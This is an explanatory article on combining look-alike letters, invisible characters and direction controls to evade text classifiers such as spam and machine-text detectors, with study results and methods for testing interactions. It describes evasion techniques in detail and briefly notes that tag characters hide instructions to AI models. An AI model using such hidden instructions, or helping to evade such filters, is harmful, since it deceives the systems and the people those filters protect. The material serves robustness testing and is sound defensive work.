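# Combined character-level obfuscation against text classifiers, and how to test for it

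## How can software and a reader see different text?

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text, such as spam or ordinary mail, abusive or acceptable, and human-written or machine-written. Character-level obfuscation changes individual characters so that the classifier assigns the wrong label while a person still reads the intended words. Spammers have long done this by replacing letters with digits. Modern character sets also allow changes that are much harder to see, such as using letters from other alphabets that look the same or inserting characters that display nothing.

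Combined obfuscation applies two or more of these techniques to the same text. Combined evasion occurs when such a text gets past a classifier that withstands each technique alone. Developers who test only one technique at a time will not find combined evasion.

Software and a reader can see different text because the reader sees shapes on a screen while software processes the numbers stored in memory, and different numbers can produce the same shapes.

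### Code points, glyphs and fonts

Unicode is the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems. Each number is a code point, and the usual notation is "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal. The Latin letter a is number 97, or 61 in hexadecimal, so its code point is U+0061, to take an example from Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, a paper about comparing strings of text. Version 18.0 of the standard came out in September 2026 and has 172,808 characters, by the count on the blog page that opens with the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026). (The consortium is the non-profit body that maintains the standard.)

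A code point identifies a character but does not specify its shape. The font determines the shape on the screen, which is called a glyph. Type designers often draw two characters alike. UnicodeFYI's *Abstract Character*, a page on a reference site, lists the small letter l, the capital I and the vertical bar as characters that can look identical. Whether a reader notices an alteration therefore depends partly on the reader's device. The overlap is larger between alphabets. Latin a and Cyrillic а have separate code points (U+0061 and U+0430) because they belong to different scripts, but most fonts draw them the same.

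Text that looks the same can be stored differently even within one alphabet. The letter Å can be the single code point U+00C5, or a plain A followed by a combining ring (U+0041 U+030A). The length of a word therefore depends on whether a program counts code points or grapheme clusters, which are roughly the units that a reader takes for single characters. Moe and Roald recommend counting grapheme clusters for any character-level measurement. The choice affects an edit budget, which is the number or share of characters that an alteration may change or insert, because a letter with a separate accent is two code points but one grapheme cluster.

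In the word "teapot", the letters e, a, p and o each have a Cyrillic lookalike, which gives 2⁴ = 16 spellings that look the same. A writer can also put a zero-width space, which is invisible, into any of the five gaps between letters, which multiplies the count by 2⁵ = 32. Most fonts display all 512 resulting sequences as "teapot", but a program that searches for the six Latin letters finds only one of them.

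### The classes of alteration

**Look-alike substitution** replaces a character with another that looks the same or nearly so, a homoglyph. "Teаpot" with a Cyrillic а in third place is an example. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a technical standard on spoofing, sorts look-alike strings by script:

- Mixed-script pairs have no script in common, as with "paypal" in Latin letters and the same word with Cyrillic а in it.
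- Whole-script pairs are mixed-script pairs in which each string keeps to a single script. The standard's example is "scope" in Latin and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic from end to end.
- Single-script pairs stay within one script. The Croatian word "ljeto" (summer) can begin with the letters l and j or with one joint character for both.

Searching for words that mix alphabets misses some look-alikes. "ѕсоре" is written entirely in Cyrillic, and the Unicode Consortium notes that it would pass a single-script test. Ordinary letters can also imitate each other. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by the blogger paultendo, gives the examples of "rn" for m and "cl" for d. Styled letters, such as the wide forms used in East Asian typography, also resemble ordinary letters but are easier to notice.

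**Invisible characters** normally display nothing. Many are layout controls, which affect line breaking, word breaking, glyph choice and text direction, according to *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's core standard. Inserting a zero-width space (U+200B) between "tea" and "pot" doesn't change how "teapot" looks. A soft hyphen (U+00AD) normally shows only where a line breaks at it. Variation selectors, which choose between forms of the preceding character, are also invisible. In version 18.0 of the standard, the Consortium recommends that software make non-conformant uses of these selectors visible, because sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

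**Combining marks** attach to the letter before them. Adding a dot below (U+0323) after the "a" in "teapot" gives "teạpot", and a hurried reader may mistake the dot for a speck on the screen. Marks can also stack until a word is hard to read. For the quoted name in an email address, the Unicode Consortium allows at most four non-spacing marks in a row and forbids using the same mark twice in a row. This suggests roughly what limits it expects ordinary spelling to stay within.

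**Direction controls** change the order in which characters appear. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and display software uses a fixed procedure, the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, to convert the order of characters in memory to their order on the screen. A control can override that procedure. If memory holds a right-to-left override (U+202E) and then the letters t, o, p, a, e, t, the screen shows "teapot". The email rules exclude most such controls from quoted names because the controls could reorder characters outside the quotation marks.

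Text of mixed direction can mislead even without a bidirectional control character. The Unicode Consortium gives an example of two strings, each with five code points: a capital letter, a Hebrew letter with a point, a digit and an angle bracket. The strings differ in both their characters and their order, yet they look alike in a left-to-right paragraph and become distinguishable only in a right-to-left one.

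**Visible changes**, such as "te4pot" and "t e a p o t", are obvious to readers, but people can still read the word with little effort. Anyone can type them on an ordinary keyboard.

### What Unicode normalisation does

Unicode normalisation is the standard way to convert equivalent sequences into one form so that a program can compare them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look the same, as the two encodings of Å do. Compatibility equivalence is looser and connects characters that may differ in appearance or behaviour, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9, or the "fi" ligature and the letters f and i.

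The procedure starts by decomposing every character into its parts, then sorts the combining marks into a fixed order. Two of the four forms stop there. The other two go on to compose the parts again wherever a suitable single code point exists. In the names of the forms, D stands for decomposition, C for composition and K for compatibility:

- **NFD** decomposes canonically. Å (U+00C5) becomes A plus a combining ring (U+0041 U+030A).
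- **NFC** decomposes canonically and then composes. A plus a combining ring becomes Å.
- **NFKD** decomposes by compatibility as well. The Fraktur letter 𝔗 (U+1D517) becomes a plain T (U+0054).
- **NFKC** does the same and then composes. An old-fashioned long s with a dot below (U+017F U+0323) becomes the single character ṣ (U+1E63), where NFKD leaves an s and a separate dot.

Applied to the a in "teapot", the two composed forms give these results:

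| In place of the plain a | After NFC | After NFKC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-width ａ (U+FF41) | unchanged | Latin a (U+0061) |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | unchanged | unchanged |
| a plus combining dot below (U+0061 U+0323) | ạ (U+1EA1) | ạ (U+1EA1) |
| a plus zero-width space (U+0061 U+200B) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Digit 4 (U+0034) | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC restores the original letter in one case out of five. The full-width ａ is a typographic variant of the Latin letter, so the standard links the two. Cyrillic а is a separate letter, and converting it to a Latin a would corrupt Russian text. Moe and Roald write that confusable characters cannot be normalised to the same code point. The consortium lists such pairs separately, in a confusables table that maps each look-alike to a common representative. The dotted ạ is also a separate letter, in Vietnamese for instance, and normalisation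 standardises its encoding without removing the dot. Normalisation cannot help with "te4pot" or "t e a p o t" either, because all four forms leave text unchanged if it contains only ASCII characters, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation.

NFKC can also damage harmless text. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they erase distinctions that can carry meaning. For example, they turn an i with a superscript 9 into "i9", losing the exponent. They also remove the letter styles that distinguish symbols in mathematical notation. The consortium compares these forms to converting text to upper or lower case, which is useful for some comparisons but a poor way to store text.

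### Tokens, scores and thresholds

Most current classifiers split text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, before processing it. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary that developers usually derive from a large body of text, and each has a number. If the vocabulary contains "tea" and "pot", the word "teapot" becomes those two tokens. If a Cyrillic а replaces the Latin a, "tea" no longer matches, and the tokeniser (the program that splits the text) falls back on shorter pieces, perhaps "te", "а" and "pot", or on single bytes.

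The bytes differ as well. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode text, the Latin a takes one byte, the Cyrillic а takes two, and the zero-width space takes three. Plain "teapot" is therefore six bytes long, while the version with one Cyrillic letter is seven and the version with one zero-width space is nine. The model receives a different input in each case, and it can recognise the word only if it has learned in training to connect these inputs. An older classifier that counts whole words is at a greater disadvantage because it treats the altered word as an unknown one.

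The classifier uses the tokens to compute a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how strongly the text resembles the kind it should flag. The system flags every text whose score reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. If the threshold is 0.5 and an alteration lowers a spam message's score from 0.95 to 0.55, the system still flags the message, and anyone who looks only at the decision would conclude that the alteration had no effect.

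Two rates describe the decisions over many texts. Recall is the share of the texts that the system ought to flag that it does flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

If 100 of 1,000 messages are spam, a filter that flags 90 of them and 18 of the other 900 messages has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise either figure but never reduce it. Recall on altered text means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that flagged every message would have perfect recall however the text was altered.

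### Ordinary uses of the same characters

A filter that flags every text containing Cyrillic letters would flag ordinary writing in Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian. Legitimate messages can also mix alphabets, as when a Russian sentence includes an English brand name. The Unicode Consortium warns that its own tests for look-alikes will probably flag many legitimate strings, because Latin and Cyrillic share so many shapes.

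Invisible characters also have ordinary uses. Thai, Lao, Khmer and Tibetan do not separate words with spaces, so writers use the zero-width space to mark where a line may break (UnicodeFYI, *Zero Width Character*). In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps two letters from connecting, which can change a word's meaning. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a six-letter sequence that means "names of" without the non-joiner and "a letter" with it. The Malayalam word for eyewitness is misspelt without the non-joiner. In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka needs the opposite character, the zero-width joiner (U+200D), to give its first syllable an acceptable shape. The emoji of a woman at a computer also depends on the joiner. It consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and a program that deletes the joiner leaves two separate pictures.

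The Unicode Consortium's advice on restricting these characters concerns identifiers, such as web addresses and user names. Since version 15.0, its general security profile for identifiers has excluded both joiners. Even for identifiers, the consortium says that a blanket exclusion makes it impossible to write common words of some languages correctly, and it defines narrow contexts in which a system may allow a joiner, such as between letters that would otherwise connect or after the sign that suppresses a vowel in Indic scripts. A non-joiner inside the Latin word "teapot" meets none of these conditions, so context separates many suspicious uses from ordinary ones. It doesn't separate them all, since in Tamil, for example, most of the sequences that the rules permit look the same with or without the joiner.

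The consortium states that its restrictions on identifiers do not apply to running text, which a classifier for mail or public posts has to handle. An overall false positive rate can also obscure the harm that crude rules do to a particular group. Suppose one in a hundred harmless messages on a service is in Persian, and the operator flags every message containing a non-joiner. The overall false positive rate rises by at most one percentage point, but the rate for people who write Persian could come close to 100 per cent.

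## What does each trick do to a classifier on its own?

An alteration affects a classifier when the program converts characters into units it can look up, before it computes a score. A keyword rule compares the characters directly, most current classifiers look up pieces of words, and a few models work on single bytes. The same Cyrillic letter can therefore hide a word completely from one program and make little difference to another.

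### One word in three spellings

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a large body of text. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often. To split a new word, the tokeniser repeats those joins in the order it learned them. Suppose it has learned four joins that matter for "teapot": t and e make "te", "te" and a make "tea", p and o make "po", and "po" and t make "pot".

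The plain spelling goes through all four joins and ends as two tokens, "tea" and "pot". If the third letter is a Cyrillic а, "te" still forms, but the next join needs a Latin a, so the result is "te", the Cyrillic letter and "pot". If the vocabulary has no token for the Cyrillic letter, many tokenisers fall back on its two bytes, which makes four tokens in all. With a zero-width space between "tea" and "pot", all four joins still succeed, and the space's three bytes end up between the two tokens.

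The effect of the invisible character depends on its position. Between "tea" and "pot", it falls where the tokeniser would have split "teapot" anyway. One place further left, it would break "tea" into "te" and "a", leaving only "pot" intact. If a tester always inserts the character in the middle of a word, the results depend on where the tokeniser splits that word.

Other tokenisers have no bytes to fall back on, so they replace anything they cannot encode with a single placeholder, the unknown token. WordPiece, the method used in the BERT family of language models, replaces whole words, so one unfamiliar letter removes the entire word. "Teapot" and "carpet" would become the same placeholder if each contained an unfamiliar letter, and the model could tell them apart only by context.

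The table assumes that neither altered character is in the sub-word vocabularies and that the program does no cleaning first:

| Program | Plain "teapot" | With Cyrillic а | With zero-width space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword rule | match | no match | no match |
| Sub-word tokens with byte fallback | tea, pot | te, D0, B0, pot | tea, E2, 80, 8B, pot |
| Whole-word placeholder | tea, pot | unknown | unknown |
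| Bytes only | 74 65 61 70 6F 74 | 74 65 D0 B0 70 6F 74 | 74 65 61 E2 80 8B 70 6F 74 |

Changing any single character in "teapot" completely defeats a keyword rule that looks for that word. Changes to the rest of the message have no effect on the rule.

A sub-word model can fail partly or completely. Each token's number maps to a list of values, called an embedding, which training adjusts whenever the token occurs. "Tea" and "pot" occur often, so their embeddings carry useful associations. The bytes D0 and B0 hardly ever occur in English text, so a model trained mostly on English has had little chance to learn what they mean between "te" and "pot". A multilingual model's training data contains the Cyrillic а many times, but in Russian words. In either case the rest of the message is intact, so the score may hardly change if the altered word is one of fifty that support the same label. It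 may collapse if the classification depended mostly on that word.

For a byte-level model, the damage is local. The look-alike leaves five of the six original bytes unchanged, and the zero-width space leaves all six. The model still has to recognise a sequence that probably never appeared in its training data, and its inputs are much longer.

### How much the tokeniser matters

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, isolated the tokeniser's effect by training fourteen language models that differ only in that component. The models share an architecture of about one billion parameters, a set of starting values and a training corpus in five languages. Each model answered simple multiple-choice questions, such as which city is the capital of France, in plain and altered versions. The measure is the share of the plain accuracy that the alteration destroys:

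relative drop = (accuracy on plain questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on plain questions

A model that answers 95 per cent of the plain questions and 76 per cent of the altered ones correctly has a relative drop of 20 per cent. Results for six of the tokenisers, with the average for all fourteen, look like this (a negative figure means that accuracy rose):

| Tokeniser | Treatment of zero-width characters | Look-alikes, English | Zero-width, Farsi | Zero-width, Chinese |
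| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mBERT | removes or converts them | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| XGLM | removes or converts them | 3% | 19% | 3% |
| Phi-3 | keeps them as tokens | 3% | 21% | −6% |
| ByT5 (bytes only) | keeps their three bytes | 6% | 32% | −11% |
| Qwen-3 | keeps them as tokens | 11% | 38% | 11% |
| Aya | keeps them as tokens | 28% | 23% | −14% |
| Average of fourteen | | 11% | 24% | −1% |

The same invisible characters reduced the models' accuracy by about a quarter in Farsi but did not reduce it in Chinese. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the Farsi result to the language's dependence on both spaces between words and rules for joining letters within them. Chinese has neither, so zero-width characters may disrupt it less. TokSuite has no zero-width test in English.

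mBERT loses the least in Farsi, as one would expect of a tokeniser that discards these characters, but XGLM has the same entry in the table and loses twice as much. A tokeniser that converted the invisible character to an ordinary space would still split the word, which might explain the gap.

Small differences in the table mean little. The English part of the benchmark has 1,180 items spread over 42 types of alteration, or about 28 per type, so the difference between a drop of 3 per cent and one of 6 per cent is roughly one answer. Aya's drop of 28 per cent is too far from the rest to dismiss for that reason.

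The visible changes did far more damage. On average, the models lost 64 per cent of their accuracy when letters were separated by spaces, as in "t e a p o t", and 67 per cent when they were separated by hyphens. These figures can't be used to rank the techniques, because the styling was applied to whole questions or whole sets of answers, while the look-alike tests may have changed fewer letters. Working with bytes offers limited protection, since ByT5 lost 69 per cent of its accuracy to the spaces.

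Full-width letters reduce performance by 57 per cent on average, but by only 7 per cent with XGLM's tokeniser, which applies NFKC normalisation. NFKC can't explain XGLM's good result on look-alikes, because it doesn't change Cyrillic letters. Phi-3's tokeniser does equally well on look-alikes without any normalisation.

Making the model bigger helped only slightly. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the same tokeniser, and the average drop over all types of alteration was 26 per cent at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22 per cent at seven billion.

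None of the models in TokSuite is a classifier, and multiple-choice questions are an easier test than filtering. A model can pick Paris from four cities if it recovers "capital" and "France" from a damaged sentence, whereas a filter's decision may depend on the one word the sender has altered. TokSuite is therefore stronger evidence that the tokeniser matters than of how much recall a filter would lose.

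### Look-alikes against detectors of machine-written text

Much of the direct evidence on look-alikes comes from programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, took 5,000 texts from the language model GPT-2 and a detector built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The detector's recall on the unaltered texts was 97.44 per cent. They then replaced 1.5 per cent of the characters in each text, choosing the positions at random:

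| Replacement (1.5% of characters) | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| None | 97.44% |
| Latin a and e with Cyrillic а and е | 13.57% |
| Latin e with Cyrillic е | 16.11% |
| Latin e with é | 18.11% |
| Latin a with Cyrillic а | 20.40% |
| Latin c with Cyrillic с | 36.94% |
| Latin p with Cyrillic р | 42.25% |

The accented é did nearly as much damage as the Cyrillic е, though a reader can see it, because the visibility of a swap makes no difference to the tokeniser. Replacing vowels did more damage than replacing consonants at the same edit budget. Wolff and Wolff don't explain this, but swaps of a and e may fall more often in short, very common words such as "the" and "and", which would supply much of the regularity that a detector relies on.

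Wolff and Wolff got the lowest recall in their paper, 0.26 per cent, by replacing every a and every e. This took a much larger edit budget, because those two letters make up about a fifth of the letters in ordinary English. Putting common misspellings in 5 per cent of the words, with no unusual characters, lowered recall to 22.68 per cent.

A further test suggests why so few swaps were enough. A language model can rank all possible next words by probability, so text that closely matches its predictions consists mostly of words with low rank numbers. Wolff and Wolff ran a small version of GPT-2 over 50 texts of each kind and found an average rank of 14 for machine-written text, 128 for human writing and 371 for machine-written text in which they had replaced every a and e. By this measure, the altered text was further from ordinary machine output than human writing was. It did not resemble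 human writing either, but the detector labelled it human. Wolff and Wolff conclude that the detector had learned the characteristics of machine-written text and labelled everything else human.

By the same logic, a filter that has learned the features of spam and passes everything else will pass spam when an alteration destroys those features. A classifier that flags everything it doesn't recognize as legitimate will flag altered text of every kind, so its recall will look excellent.

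*SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) applied look-alike characters to five datasets and tested seven detectors of machine-generated text. Under attack, the detectors tended to give every text the same label, which was "human" for some detectors and "machine" for others. The average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labelling and about 0 for random guessing, fell from 0.64 to −0.01.

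Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, repeated the look-alike test with a RoBERTa detector and newer texts, most of them from the language model Bloomz. They varied the share of characters that they replaced:

| Share replaced | Average swaps per text | Texts that evaded detection | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
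| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

At a swap rate of 20 per cent, the detection rate had fallen from 100 to 59 per cent, and it fell no further at 30 per cent. The mean score, in the last column, is always close to the share of texts detected, as it would be if nearly every text scored close to 0 or 1. If so, the look-alikes moved some texts' scores from near 1 to near 0 and barely changed the rest, rather than lowering all the scores gradually.

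This detector held up much better than the one from 2020, which lost most of its recall when 1.5 per cent of the characters were swapped. Part of the difference may come from its tendency to label text as machine-written. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it gave that label to 76.3 per cent of formal human texts (abstracts of scientific papers), and it may keep doing so when look-alikes have destroyed the evidence. If so, its resistance is partly a side effect of a false positive rate that no operator could accept. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false positives, but recall on unaltered machine text dropped to 1.2 per cent. We can therefore learn almost nothing about look-alikes from the 97 per cent evasion rate at that threshold, because nearly all machine text evaded the detector without them.

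The paper doesn't give the number of texts in the look-alike test, and it reports the evasion rate at the default threshold as 30 per cent in one place and 41 per cent in others. Creanga and Dinu attribute the effect to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because RoBERTa's tokeniser builds its vocabulary from bytes and can represent any character.

Look-alikes can also cause errors in a program that runs before the classifier. Creanga and Dinu tested a second kind of detector, which extracts the verbs from a text and analyses their sequence. With 30 per cent of the characters replaced, extraction failed outright in only 5.2 per cent of cases, but the verbs extracted before and after the change overlapped by just 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extraction program gave no error message, so an operator monitoring it for crashes would have noticed very little.

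### Invisible characters and other hidden controls

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) sorted imperceptible alterations into four classes: invisible characters, look-alikes, reorderings and deletions. Reorderings use characters that control text direction. Deletions use control characters such as the backspace, which some display software carries out by erasing the previous character. If the stored text is "teax", a backspace and "pot", such software shows "teapot", but the tokeniser also receives the x and the backspace.

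Boucher and colleagues tested each class on tasks including translation and toxic-comment detection. They reported that a single alteration could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and that three could break most models. They used optimisation to search for damaging alterations, which is a harsher test than Wolff and Wolff's random replacement. One well-placed character may do more harm than a dozen random ones, so an edit budget means little unless the tester also says how the positions were chosen.

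Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, focused on zero-width characters. They inserted these characters into hateful tweets and sent the results to twelve commercial language services, only one of which withstood the technique. They traced the weakness to the step that converts text to numbers before the model processes it. Providers have had five years to change that step, so the count is weak evidence about current services.

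Senders of unwanted mail now use the technique on a very large scale. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, Microsoft, September 2026) describes one such campaign. The messages offered business loans and credit lines, a common lure in phishing (mail that tricks people into giving up money or passwords). The senders put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". It came from the Unicode Tags block, whose characters mirror the basic Latin ones but normally display nothing. "Funding" was sent as "fun", a tag space and "ding". The tag space takes four bytes in UTF-8, so the word grew from seven bytes to eleven.

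Microsoft's researchers found the campaign by accident. They had written a rule to search mail for tag characters because attackers had used them to hide instructions to AI models. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. At its peak, the campaign exceeded 2.3 million messages a day. Microsoft's post dates the peak to both 11 February and 26 February, as The Next Web points out in *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word ‘funding’ in spam*. The senders nearly stopped at weekends, and volumes stayed high until the middle of May.

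The tag characters may have hurt the senders more than they helped. Ordinary mail hardly ever contains them, so they can make a message easier to detect even while they make its words harder to recognise. The main legitimate uses Microsoft found were the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which the first version of the rule had flagged by mistake. The post doesn't compare these messages with unaltered ones, so there is no evidence in it that the technique improved delivery. The wider campaign had begun without tag characters and continued after the senders dropped them.

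According to Microsoft, layers of its filter that did not depend on spotting the tag characters flagged more than 99 per cent of the messages. These layers included the reputation of senders, internet addresses and links, authentication checks, and machine-learning classification of spam and phishing. Because the figure covers all these layers together, it puts no lower limit on the text classifier's recall. The other layers could have flagged more than 99 per cent of the messages even if the classifier flagged none.

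If a text classifier catches only 14 per cent of altered messages in a laboratory test, other checks in a mail system may still stop most of the remaining 86 per cent before they reach people's inboxes. The laboratory figure is closer to the real risk when the system has little besides the text to check, as with a forum that accepts anonymous posts or a tool that checks pasted essays. Even a well-protected mail system can let through a lot of mail. If it misses 1 per cent of 2.3 million messages a day, that is 23,000 messages, though a rule for tag characters might catch some of them.

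A tester can measure the text classifier alone by sending it the same message plain and altered, keeping the sender and links fixed, and comparing the two scores. ActiveCampaign, the mailing platform the senders had abused, told Microsoft that it had tested the technique on its own content moderation and that messages with invisible characters received the same verdicts as their plain equivalents, but it gave no figures.

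## Why can two tricks succeed together when each fails alone?

A filter that catches each of two alterations alone can miss a message that combines them. At least four mechanisms can cause this, and one of them is in the cleaning code rather than the classifier.

### What counts as combined evasion

Take a text that the classifier should flag and an edit budget of k characters. Combined evasion occurs when all three of these conditions hold:

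- The classifier flags every version of the text that has up to k look-alikes and no other change.
- It flags every version that has up to k invisible characters and no other change.
- It misses at least one version that contains both, with no more than k edits in total, and a person can still read that version as the original.

Nobody can try every version, so in practice "every" means every version the tester tried. This makes it easy to find combined evasion where there is none. If a tester tries one random placement of look-alikes and then searches a thousand mixed versions for one that gets through, the result proves little, because a search of a thousand look-alike versions might have succeeded too. The single-trick and mixed tests therefore have to allow the same number of attempts as well as the same number of edits.

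*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a method of searching for damaging combinations, uses one notation for single and combined alterations. Each technique has a level, and level 0 means no change. For two techniques with levels from 0 to 5, (3, 0) means look-alike characters alone at level 3, (0, 2) means invisible characters alone at level 2, and (3, 2) means both. Four techniques with six levels each give 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. Only 20 of these use exactly one technique, so a suite that applies techniques one at a time covers less than 2 per cent of them.

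### Three adversaries

The same classifier can look strong or weak depending on what the tester allows the adversary to do. One adversary knows a single technique and uses it on every text. Another knows several and picks the most damaging one for each text. A third can apply several to the same text. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared all three on images. They trained a model to read handwritten digits despite two kinds of change, faint noise in the pixels and small rotations and shifts, and tested it on 1,000 images:

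| What the adversary may do | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Add noise to every image | 89.6% |
| Rotate and shift every image | 85.6% |
| Use whichever of the two is worse for each image | 83.8% |
| Apply both to the same image, within a shared budget | 62.6% |

Under the shared budget, an adversary who used 40 per cent of the permitted rotation could use only 60 per cent of the permitted noise. Picking whichever change did more damage to each image lowered the model's accuracy by less than 2 points beyond rotation alone. Mixing the two within the same total budget lowered it by a further 21 points.

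The gap was smaller on a set of small colour photographs, where accuracy fell from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent when the adversary could mix noise with rotation. It was smaller still for two kinds of pixel noise, where accuracy fell from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. Tramèr and Boneh also offer theorems for this difference. Mixing seems to help most when the two changes are different in kind, as swapping a letter and inserting an invisible character are. But letters, unlike images, can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so these figures don't predict how much recall a text filter would lose.

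In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) attacked a text classifier with a search that can combine several kinds of change in one comment. The search ranks the words of an abusive comment by how much each contributes to the classifier's score, then alters them in that order until the comment passes. For each word, it can use a synonym, a look-alike, or an inserted, deleted or transposed character. On Wikipedia comments, the search succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time with synonyms alone and 99.3 per cent with all the options. On tweets, the figures were 66.7 and 72.2 per cent.

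The attack with the full choice of changes also made more queries to the classifier, averaging 48 per tweet against 41 for synonyms alone. Some of the gain may come from those extra attempts, and some may come from character changes that would have worked without any synonyms. A test of combined techniques therefore needs a separate result for each technique.

### Measuring the interaction

The figures in this table are invented. Each altered text has ten edits, and the combined version has five of each kind.

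| Version of the spam messages (invented figures) | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | 95% |
| Ten look-alikes | 92% |
| Ten invisible characters | 91% |
| Five of each | 55% |
| Prediction from the two single techniques | about 88% |

The prediction assumes that the techniques act independently. Look-alikes leave the classifier with 92/95 of its original detections, and invisible characters leave it with 91/95. If neither technique makes the other more or less effective, both together should leave it with the product of these shares:

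predicted recall = 0.95 × (0.92 / 0.95) × (0.91 / 0.95) = 0.92 × 0.91 / 0.95 ≈ 0.88

The interaction is the actual effect minus the predicted one. The combination lowers recall by 40 points and the predicted drop was 7, so the interaction is 33 points.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a related method for testing combinations, predicts combined accuracy by multiplying the two accuracies directly, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Here that would give 84 per cent, because it double-counts the plain messages that the classifier misses. Dividing by the plain recall removes the double counting. This correction is small when plain recall is high and grows as plain recall falls. With a plain recall of 70 per cent and two techniques that have no effect, the direct product would predict 49 per cent instead of 70.

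Counting messages also gives the 33 points. Suppose that the 5 in 100 messages that get through unaltered also get through when altered. Look-alikes then let 3 more through, and invisible characters let 4 more through. An adversary who picks the better technique for each message can therefore get at most 12 in 100 past the classifier, which keeps recall at 88 per cent or higher. But 45 get through when the techniques are combined, so the classifier would have flagged at least 33 of them if either technique had been used alone. In real data, an alteration sometimes causes the classifier to flag a message that it had missed, so a tester should record the decision on every version of every message rather than work back from the totals.

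A gap of 33 points is unlikely to be chance, but a smaller one may be. If the true recall is 88 per cent, the result on a sample of N messages has a standard deviation of √(0.88 × 0.12 / N), which is 1 point for 1,000 messages and just over 3 points for 100. A shortfall of 5 points is therefore good evidence of an interaction with 1,000 messages, but weak evidence with 100. To test many combinations at once, Arif and colleagues square each gap, divide it by its expected variance and add up the results, which gives a chi-squared test of independence. By their rule, the test needs at least 67 messages to be valid when the predicted recall is 88 per cent. The test treats the prediction as exact, but it also comes from a sample, so borderline results are less certain than the test suggests.

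### Why the edit budget has to be equal

If the combined version had ten edits of each kind, its recall of 55 per cent might be due only to the total of twenty edits. Twenty look-alikes alone might have lowered recall just as far.

The look-alike test by Creanga and Dinu shows how easily a prediction that assumes independence can mislead. Their detector caught 87 per cent of texts when they replaced 5 per cent of the characters and 68 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. If the second 5 per cent is treated as a different technique, independence predicts a detection rate of 0.87 × 0.87, or 76 per cent, so look-alikes appear to have an interaction of 8 points with more look-alikes. Going from 10 to 20 per cent reverses the gap, with a predicted rate of 46 per cent and an actual rate of 59. Both gaps arise with a single technique because the damage isn't proportional to the number of edits.

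The number of edits can't explain why recall falls below the predicted 88 per cent in the invented table, because every altered message has ten edits. The prediction is even too pessimistic for such a test, since it allows for the full damage of ten look-alikes and ten invisible characters, while the combined version has only five of each.

Wolff and Wolff's results include a comparison at an equal budget, though only within a single class of technique. With 1.5 per cent of the characters replaced, swapping a mixture of a's and e's lowered recall by 2 to 3 points more than swapping e's alone, which was the more effective single swap.

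In the text tasks of both papers by Arif and colleagues, the level of a technique is the number of edits, so a tester can compare (2, 3) with (5, 0) and (0, 5), all of which have five edits. A budget counted in words is harder to keep equal. Bespalov and colleagues set a limit of 10 per cent of the words in a text, but their search changed an average of 19 per cent of the words in tweets, perhaps because changing even one word exceeds the limit in a tweet of fewer than ten words.

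Testers can also hold constant how closely the altered text resembles the original, as Arif and colleagues did in TESTNAV. One of their tasks was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and they altered the text with synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation changes. They looked for settings that no other setting could beat on both damage and resemblance. When they measured resemblance by comparing short runs of characters, they found 13 such settings, of which 2 used one technique, 7 used two, 2 used three and 2 used all four.

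Of the 13 best settings, 11 were combinations, but this is weak evidence that combining tricks helps, because 98 per cent of all the settings were combinations. The share of pairs is more informative, since they made up 12 per cent of all the settings but more than half of the best ones. A tester of look-alikes would need a different measure of resemblance, because this one would treat a Cyrillic а as a wrong letter, although a reader sees no change.

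### Used-up margin

Many classifiers first compute a raw score that can take any value, and then convert it to the range from 0 to 1. With the usual conversion, a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. Suppose the threshold is at that point, a spam message has a raw score of +3, and each technique lowers it by 2:

| Version | Raw score | Score from 0 to 1 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | +3 | 0.95 | flagged |
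| Look-alikes | +1 | 0.73 | flagged |
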